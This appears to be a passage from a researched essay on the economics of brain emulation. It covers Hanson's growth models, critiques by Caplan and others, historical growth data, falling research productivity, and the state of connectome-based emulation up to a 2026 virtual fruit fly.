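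In Hanson's model, human wages rise with output per person as long as machine workers are too expensive to build. Once computers become cheap enough, investors build machine workers until these earn the same return as ordinary computers. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years.

The steady rate of growth in the model is

*g* = (*t* + *αh* + *γs*)/(1 − *β* − *γ*)

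Here *t* is the growth of general technology (1 per cent a year), *h* is the growth of the human population (1.5 per cent) and *s* is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 per cent). The exponents on labour, other capital and computers are *α*, *β* and *γ*. Before the change they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, and growth is 4.3 per cent a year. After the change, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, so *α* is 0 and *γ* is 0.27. Growth rises to 45 per cent a year, and the time the economy takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months.

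Most of this increase comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of only 4.3 per cent after the change, which happens to be the economy's starting rate. In this model, copying allows progress in hardware to affect all labour, not just a small computer sector.

In one of Hanson's variations, people pay for certain services only if a human provides them, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In another variation, computers take over jobs one by one, starting with those in which humans have the smallest advantage. Even then, computers' share of job types could rise from 25 to 75 per cent in four years, assuming that the human advantage is three times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom and that output per person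 grows by 22 per cent a year.

In the most dramatic version, technology improves with experience of production, so faster growth brings faster progress. Reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. This version is a poor basis for a forecast because such small changes in the exponent alter the result so much. Hanson used the version with fixed rates of technical progress for the rest of the paper.

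### The estimate of a month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks. He used a working figure of one month, which is eighteen times faster than in his 2001 model. His main reason for expecting faster growth was that factories could make workers as fast as they make other capital, though he also expected stronger competition and a larger role for computers. Growth would therefore depend on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. He estimated that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make machines equivalent to those they contain.

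Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticized the estimate in posts on Econlib (2016). In the first post, he quoted Hanson's example of a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. If the other half could be made as fast, the printer could reproduce itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. Hanson's other argument extrapolates from earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth, and its strength depends on the historical record.

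Caplan thought that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent such growth. Zoning rules alone might be enough, and even the most permissive governments have many regulations, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. Natural resources and suitable locations could run short. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual speed. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most, even if emulations existed.

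Hanson replied that a sceptic could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He agreed that obstacles might delay an emulation economy, but asked whether they would last forever when removing them might let a city or nation dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he added that growth rates had twice jumped more than fiftyfold in less than the previous doubling time.

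Caplan's best point was his reply that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, and its mines, power stations and chip plants must all keep up. The time a printer takes to copy its parts is a poor guide to how long it takes to open a mine. But Caplan gives no reason why the obstacles should keep growth from even doubling, far short of the tenfold increase in Hanson's cautious model. His one-in-a-million figure reflects a general distrust of fantastic claims, not an estimate of any particular bottleneck.

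### Inputs that stay scarce

In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones draw on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

How much this matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. Suppose 80 per cent of spending goes to work that emulations can do and 20 per cent to some scarce necessity. If the two are poor substitutes, a common formula with the same form as Amdahl's law implies that output grows by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/*n*) when the supply of emulated work grows by a factor of *n*. Even a thousandfold increase in emulated work raises output less than fivefold. The equation *Y* = *A* *K*ᵃ *L*¹⁻ᵃ assumes easier substitution. With an exponent of 0.8 on emulated work, the same increase would raise output about 250 times.

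Hanson's 2001 models all assume the easier kind of substitution, which is why jobs reserved for humans lengthen the doubling time only from 18 to 27 months. If the economy could not do without those jobs and nobody could do them any faster, they would take up a growing share of spending and eventually limit how fast the whole economy could grow.

Emulations should be less limited by missing human skills than most kinds of automation, since an emulation can do what the scanned person could do. Hanson expects perhaps a fifth of emulations to do physical work through artificial bodies. The bottlenecks are more likely to be land, energy, raw materials, legal permission and processes that take a fixed time.

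### Copied researchers

The models so far mostly treat technical progress as given, but an owner could also copy researchers. Growth economists often describe the production of new ideas with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *d* *R*ᵐ *A*ᵖ

The left side is the rate at which technology improves. On the right side, *R* is research effort and *d* is a constant. The exponent *m* measures the return to parallel effort. If *m* is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas in the same time, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *p* measures how past ideas affect new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help later researchers and negative if they mainly use up the easy problems.

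With a fixed number of researchers and *p* below 1, the growth rate of technology falls as technology improves. Among humans, better technology doesn't automatically produce more researchers. Among emulations it could, because higher output pays for more copies. Suppose that research effort rises in proportion to technology, so *R* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* then gives a growth rate of

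*d* *k*ᵐ *A*ᵐ⁺ᵖ⁻¹

If *m* + *p* equals 1, technology grows at a constant rate. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows. If it is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, which in the model becomes infinite at a definite date.

That date may be far away. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year and *m* + *p* is 1.5, the first three doublings take about 29, 21 and 15 years, and the equation reaches infinity after 100 years. If *m* + *p* is 1.1, the first two doublings take about 33 and 31 years, and the equation reaches infinity after 500 years. Growth in this second case would look much like steady growth for generations. Knowing that growth accelerates without limit is therefore not enough to tell whether the people alive at the start would have time to react.

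Reinvestment could make acceleration easier than this condition implies. In the worked example with hardware, owners use profits to buy more copies even when technology does not improve, so research effort can grow without new ideas. If returns to investment stay constant and some of the copies do research, growth accelerates for any *m* above zero. The difficulty of finding ideas would affect when growth accelerated, but only a shortage of something else could stop the acceleration.

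In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, presented the research loop without equations. His example was a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever steps into it. He argued that much of the economy is organised around a few people whose time is scarce. Some copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, for example, could investigate all the ideas she has no time for, and others could take up physics or computer science.

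Karnofsky then described how more people could produce more ideas, which would raise output and support more people. He thinks this loop operated for much of history. It stopped with the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children, and the Duplicator would restore it.

Karnofsky's numerical example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit of resources a year. Every ten units pay for one duplicate, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent a year. In the second year there are 110 people, each producing 1.05 units, which pays for between 11 and 12 more duplicates. The population grows by 10 per cent in the first year and 10.5 per cent in the second, and this growth rate doubles about every 14 years. His spreadsheet eventually reached numbers too large for Google Sheets, while a version with ordinary exponential population growth ran for about 1,000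 years without difficulty. He concluded that the economy might double every year or month until it reached physical limits.

The example shows how the loop works but not how strong it would be. It assumes that ideas continue to raise productivity by 5 per cent a year. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that ideas may get harder to find, in which case a larger population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty does.

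### More copies or faster copies

Hanson assumes that the cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range of speeds, so a thousand copies at human speed would cost about as much as one copy running a thousand times faster. Either way, the owner gets the same number of hours of work. This is why he lists the idea that fast minds would greatly increase economic growth as one of the "myths" on the subject.

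Speed does change how people can organise work. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One manager running 21 times faster could replace all 21. Speed also helps in a race to finish one piece of software, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

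Research can gain much more from faster minds than from more copies. If *N* copies all run *s* times faster than humans and never wait for anything, the equation for ideas becomes d*A*/d*t* = *d* *s* *N*ᵐ *A*ᵖ. With *m* at 0.5, making a hundred times as many copies produces ideas ten times faster, while running the original researchers a hundred times faster produces ideas a hundred times faster, because they can still build on each other's results in the usual order.

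There is some dispute about how low *m* is. In arguing that human-level AI was far away, Hanson claimed that increases in research funding usually bring much less than proportionate progress. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, looked up Hanson's evidence for his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. He found a study of government funding for agricultural research, which he thought was a weak basis for a claim about AI. But if Hanson is right about research in general, copying researchers would also bring much less than proportionate progress.

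Amdahl's law also limits the gains from faster researchers, because they still have to wait for experiments. Suppose experiments that nobody can speed up, such as testing how a material ages, take a fifth of a project's time. Doing everything else ten times faster makes the whole project about 3.6 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster makes the project about 4.8 times faster, but even infinitely fast thought could not make it more than five times faster.

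More copies could run more experiments in parallel, given enough laboratories, but they could not start an experiment that depends on the result of an unfinished one. Careful planning might help more than adding copies. A fast researcher could spend years of its own time choosing each experiment, and if this halved the time needed for experiments, the maximum gain would rise from fivefold to tenfold. Experiments would limit progress less in mathematics and much of software, and more in medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years.

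This limit is a greater problem for an intelligence explosion than for Hanson's forecast. He expects innovation to matter less in an emulation economy than in today's, because the emulation economy would grow mainly by adding hardware and workers. It could become enormous while science advanced only a few times faster than now. An explosion that depended on new discoveries would also require shorter experiments.

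### Who would gain from the growth

Falling wages need not make humans poor. If people own a constant share of all capital, their income grows with the economy even when nobody will pay for their work. If the economy doubled every month, a $1,000 investment that kept pace would be worth about $4 million after a year. Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized", arguing that they would be fabulously wealthy and apparently still in charge.

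People without assets would not benefit from this. Hanson advised readers in 1994 to depend less on income from their own labour by buying shares or even selling part of their future wages. He thought that if voters insisted on action, politicians would do better to tax emulations and compensate the losers than to ban copying. Hughes doubted that most people would trust such an arrangement, and favoured a guaranteed basic income and regulation to slow the transition. Total wealth could rise enough to make everyone better off, as Hanson argued, but the growth models do not show that it would be shared that way.

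Bill Woolsey, a commenter on one of Caplan's posts, asked what goods emulations would make in an emulation economy, and for whom. Hanson replied that it would be a subsistence economy, so most of its output would be what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Much of the growth would therefore consist of more emulations and the equipment to support them.

Alexander took this further by imagining an "Ascended Economy" in which companies run by algorithms sell to each other, with no people at any stage. He saw Hanson's world as an early step towards it, because employers could give emulations the equivalent of stimulant drugs or take control of their brains' reward centres. Workers might then be unable to think about anything except their task.

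In *Alexander on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's claims about what cheap emulations would do to society. They disagreed about how likely the scenario was and how much such lives would be worth. Hanson also doubted that thoughtless workers would be the most productive, because breaks make people more productive and a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. But his evidence comes from workers with ordinary human brains, and engineers who could edit emulations might find ways to keep the benefits of rest without the leisure.

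Caplan thought owners would copy the most docile people and treat them as slaves, using pain and the threat of death to make them work. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan answered that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists succeeded quickly while working in fear of execution. Caplan also checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged 80 per cent of the claims wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same answers and traced half of the disagreements to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots.

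Slavery would matter a great deal to the emulations but would probably have little effect on the rate of growth. An enslaved copy needs the same hardware as a paid one, so if wages are already close to the cost of that hardware, an owner saves little by not paying them.

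## What the history of growth and research shows

Hanson's estimate that an economy of emulations would double every month depends partly on history. World growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and he argues that another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to weeks. Sceptics cite evidence that each new advance in chips, crops or medicines takes more researchers than the last. These accounts can both be right, and whether an explosion follows depends on how many new researchers the income from each advance can pay for.

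### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to the total output of the world economy over two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred it from population estimates, assuming that poor populations grow faster as their incomes rise. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer estimates, which gave him 54 data points. He then described the series as a combination of three exponential curves, each with a constant doubling time.

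| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Increase in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 580-fold so far |

The date of 2020 for industry comes from how Hanson joined the curves. If *x* is the output of the old economy and *y* that of the new one, he took the total to be the *b*-th root of *x*ᵇ + *y*ᵇ. The faster curve takes over suddenly when *b* is large and very slowly when *b* is close to zero. The best fit for farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other. In this model the industrial revolution was only half complete in 2020, so the economy had not yet reached its new doubling time of 6.3 years.

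Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster with industry. Hanson added a third, earlier jump by comparing the growth of the early human population with that of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next jump were as large as one of these three, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

These figures look more precise than they are. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponential curves, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. Extrapolating from that fit gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days. In a 2008 article quoted by the economist Kling (2008), Hanson gave a doubling time of a week to a month.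 He also estimated that the economy would double annually within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. People who waited for clear evidence of a jump would have little time to respond.

The date of the next jump is even less certain. One of Hanson's methods put it in 1976 or 1996, and others gave dates between 2067 and 2120. He tested the three-curve model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and using it to predict how much output would grow by 2000. It predicted 22-fold growth, but output actually grew 37-fold.

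At the halfway point of 2020, the formula implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates, but actual growth has been lower. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, noted that the world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in 1965 and only about 3.5 per cent three doublings later. The commenter thought such a decline was unprecedented and that growth might already have peaked.

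Hanson's curves also don't show what would cause another jump. He suggested that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. Emulation is a plausible cause, but the argument for it comes from his economic models, not the historical data.

### Population and invention

Population growth is the closest historical precedent for adding minds to an economy. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology raised population rather than income per person. The percentage growth rate of population should therefore have been proportional to population size, which is faster than exponential growth.

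Kremer's data fit this prediction fairly well until recent decades. Annual population growth averaged about 0.037 per cent between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, and about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

A correlation between two things that both rose over time is weak evidence that one caused the other, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, when European voyages reconnected them, and they had. The Old World had about 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's,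 but its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and handled stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

The comparison is ingenious, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than population. A larger continent, for example, has more wild plants and animals to domesticate. When Kremer set his simplest model to match the Old World's density, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

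Kremer's mechanism may also work less well for copies. It assumes that each person has a separate chance of a good idea, but a thousand copies of one engineer may all think of the same thing. On the other hand, Kremer, like Karnofsky, attributed the end of the historical pattern to the demographic transition, which copying would avoid.

### The dispute over the ancient figures

Kremer's result is a form of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and a projection reaches infinity on a definite date. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence for such a trend before the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates showed no clear hyperbolic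 pattern. Garfinkel agreed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a trend lasting thousands of years.

Christiano accepted much of this in a reply. The apparent acceleration after AD 1 would disappear if the population estimate for that year were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and he thought the true error could easily be larger. But he argued that bad data cannot support Garfinkel's alternative of three separate exponential curves. That model has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating trend, so it should fit better even if it is false. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are best, and Christiano thought three exponentials fitted that period very badly.

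David Roodman had modelled long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his own reply to Garfinkel, he wrote the growth rate as

*g* = *s* *y*ᴮ

where *y* is output or population and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, growth is proportional to size, as Kremer found. Roodman complained that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when any value above 0 is enough for accelerating growth and an eventual infinity. His own estimate for world output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55. With that value, a tenfold larger economy grows about 3.5 times faster, instead of ten times faster.

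Roodman's model also gives some support to the idea of separate jumps. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. That result is mildly surprising and does not refute the model, but Roodman was open to the view that growth accelerates in episodes. He pointed out that episodes would not make an explosion less likely. If Hanson's jumps continued, the one after next could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds, though Hanson expected physical limits to end such a series within a few decades.

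In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. A long period of slow growth therefore does not guarantee more slow growth. But this history is not enough to predict the size of another acceleration, because the separate-jumps view has only two economic examples and growth has not followed the hyperbolic trend since the 1960s. Roodman noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, and he thought nobody could be sure whether this one would.

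### The rising cost of ideas

Modern figures on research are much better. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output by the number of researchers working to improve it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the estimate includes equipment as well as people.

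"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity has fallen in several fields, and its best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. But each doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in this field has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

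| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Annual fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity | 1930–2015 | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 3.4% to 9.9% |
| New drugs | New types of molecule approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.7% |
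| Listed US firms | Sales | Three decades | 11.1% |

The range for crops covers the four species and counts only research on the plants themselves. For cancer, the lower figure counts all scientific publications as research effort, and the higher one counts only clinical trials. At the rate for the US economy, research productivity halves about every 13 or 14 years, so the number of researchers has to double that often to keep growth steady. The blog Nintil cites a later study by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and also found that research productivity declined.

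DeLong asked in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* why the benchmark should be a constant percentage gain per researcher. In absolute terms, a chip designer today adds far more transistors in a year than one did in 1971. For emulation, however, percentages are the right measure, because doubling the computing power doubles the number of copies it can run, whether from a thousand or from a billion.

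More recently, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) disputed the cause of the decline in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed US firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had increased. The link between patents and growth was fairly stable, but the part of growth unrelated to patents had fallen. If they are right, discovery is less difficult than the figure for the whole economy suggests. This would not clearly help the case for an explosion, because extra researchers might not fix whatever else is slowing growth. Patents are also an imperfect measure of discovery, because firms can patent smaller ideas.

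### How many researchers each advance must buy

The equation for new ideas in the economic models had two exponents, *m* for the return to parallel effort and *p* for the effect of past ideas. When technology grows at a steady rate, *m* times the growth rate of research effort equals 1 − *p* times the growth rate of technology. The returns to research can then be expressed as a single number:

*r* = *m*/(1 − *p*) = (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of research effort)

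This is convenient because it requires no separate estimate of *m*, which is hard to measure. The earlier condition for accelerating growth, *m* + *p* > 1, then becomes *r* > 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that line. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.14 for corn, 0.3 for the whole US economy and 5 for computer chips. Kremer's imply an *r* of 2 for modern economies, because he compared productivity growth of 2 per cent with population growth of 1 per cent. The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, so his figure overstates what a given increase in researchers would achieve.

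With a fixed number of researchers, an *r* of 0.3 rules out an explosion. If productivity started out growing at 1.6 per cent a year, its growth would slow to about a sixth of that rate within a century as ideas got harder to find. Productivity would then be about 1.8 times its starting level, compared with five times if growth had stayed steady.

Copying changes the result because it can increase the supply of researchers. Keeping growth steady for a century would take about 160 times as many researchers, which is hard to imagine with humans. In Hanson's cautious model the economy doubles every 18 months, and if the number of emulated researchers grew as fast, it would increase 160-fold in 11 years. With *r* at 0.3, productivity could then grow by about 15 per cent a year, roughly nine times the historical rate. That would transform the world within a decade or two, though the estimate assumes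 that experiments keep up with the researchers and that copies are as useful as new people. An owner might do better by copying only exceptionally able researchers, since the data describe average ones.

For growth to sustain itself, each advance must lead to enough new research. In general, a 1 per cent improvement in technology has to increase research effort by more than 1/*r* per cent, which is about 3 per cent for the whole economy. In Kremer's model, a 1 per cent improvement in pre-industrial farming would, by coincidence, also have supported about 3 per cent more people if land accounted for a third of the value of output. For emulations on a fixed budget, a 1 per cent fall in the cost of hardware buys only about 1 per cent more copies, so acceleration would also require owners to reinvest their profits in more copies. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from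 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes the same feedback for AI.

Chip research would need no such help if its past returns continued. Each doubling of transistor numbers has required only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. If emulations did all the research and twice the transistors could run twice as many of them, each doubling would increase the number of researchers by 100 per cent. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take just over a year if *m* is 1, or about a year and a half if *m* is 0.5, and later ones would be faster still.

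Of the cases in the research data, this one most favours an explosion, but it depends on conditions that the data do not cover. More transistors do not always make a brain model cheaper to run. The researcher count also omits much of the work in other industries that made better chips possible, so the true value of *r* is probably below 5. It could be much lower and still exceed 1, but the years needed to build each chip factory would limit the pace.

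## How far brain emulation has got, and what running one would cost

An intelligence explosion driven by emulated chip designers would first require faithful brain emulations, and nobody has built one of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. Planning usually starts from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then in worms, fish, flies, mice and humans, and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

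Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none.

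### From a brain to a running model

The first step is to preserve the brain chemically after death, because every method that can show individual synapses across a whole brain destroys it. Technicians then cut the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

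Microscopes are still far too slow to image a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so the same schedule would take well over 100,000 of them. Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. It swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it can also label proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot detect. One team recently imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, a single microscope would need about 900,000 years for a human brain, but many microscopes can work in parallel, and preserved tissue can be stored until it is imaged.

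Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Tracing a fruit fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in 2018, while a later project needed 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron. Human tissue is harder to trace. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, and the first release of that map included only 104 fully corrected cells out of about 16,000.

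The total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher at present, because human neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

A finished map shows which cells connect, but researchers must still infer how each cell responds to its inputs and how it changes with experience. They can infer some properties from the anatomy. In mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength. For most others, they need recordings from living animals or information about the molecules in each cell.

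The modellers then choose how much detail to simulate. The simplest common model, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and calculate the currents through its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes. Simulating every atom is not feasible, because such simulations usually cover at most a few microseconds, while a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Nobody knows which level of detail would preserve a person's abilities.

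A brain model also needs a body, real or virtual, to supply sensations and carry out movements. It is unclear how closely this body must match the original. People can lose limbs or hearing without losing their memories, which suggests that a generic body might be enough. But motor skills depend on the proportions of a particular body, and hormones constantly affect mood and motivation.

Finally, researchers have to test the emulation. Small errors grow over time, so even a very good emulation would eventually behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed accepting any difference smaller than the brain's own variation when it repeats the same task. In a current benchmark called ZAPBench, a model uses ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish to predict the next thirty. Other researchers would judge a virtual animal by whether its behaviour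 can be distinguished from a real animal's.

### What researchers have mapped and recorded

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, from different individuals | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but corrections unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain, but without separating every cell |
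| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About one million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% | About 100 neurons from one probe |

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, the worm's connectome was the only complete one. Recording of neural activity has also improved since then. Electrodes could follow a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now follow several thousand. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, has gone from a few thousand neurons to about a million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for the speed of each method, recordings capture about a hundred times more information per second than in 2008. Still, no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells.

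A wiring map explains little by itself. Biologists have had one of the worm's nervous system for almost forty years, but the most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, appeared only in 2024. It represents 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in great detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. It can crawl in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it, but it has no other behaviours and cannot learn.

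One reason is that neurons also influence each other outside their synapses. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some cells release chemicals that act on others at a distance. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and models still mostly leave them out. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

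Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits the models more than any other problem. Different settings for the cells and synapses can produce the same overall activity, so a model may fit the recordings even if its settings are wrong. More data would help, but the amount needed may be very large. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict activity without any detailed biology. The networks could predict about 20 steps ahead, or some 14 seconds. If the trend in their results continued, predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

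This approach may be impossible in mammals. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can separate individual cells only in the top millimetre or so of a living mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of the mouse's 70 million neurons at once. They propose working out in small animals how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules being similar across species. Worms may be a poor guide because many of their neurons send graded signals rather than firing in spikes, as most human neurons do.

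### The virtual fly of 2026

The fruit fly has the best combination of a complete map and interesting behaviour. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, which had taken 33 person-years to proofread. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used the chemical that the sending neuron was thought to release to determine whether the connection excites or inhibits.

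Shiu's team adjusted only one number, a scaling factor for the strength of all synapses, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a particular feeding neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then compared 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. This is strong evidence that wiring determines much of simple behaviour. However, the team had chosen circuits that biologists already understood well, and every neuron in the model stays silent until something stimulates it, unlike neurons in a living brain.

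In March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video on X of a virtual fly that this model partly controlled. The fly follows taste cues towards some banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company then published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the project as an integration of existing brain and body models. Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, was on the team and holds shares in the company.

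The program passes information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar activates the model's taste neurons, for example, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The program then reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. Two types control turning, another sets walking speed and others start grooming. The fly's legs move realistically because separate controllers have learned to imitate how real flies walk. Eon Systems compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

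Calling this fly an "upload" would be misleading, because an upload is supposed to copy one individual, including what it has learned. Eon's fly combines the wiring of one female with a separate model of the visual system, a body based on an X-ray scan and standard values for how cells respond. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, as are any memories the original fly had.

The video also makes the brain appear to control the body more than it does. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon's program uses only a handful, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Signals from the visual model reach the simulated brain, but the company describes them as "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly influence what the fly does. The realistic walk is therefore evidence about the controllers, not the connectome. Eon warned that the result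 does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

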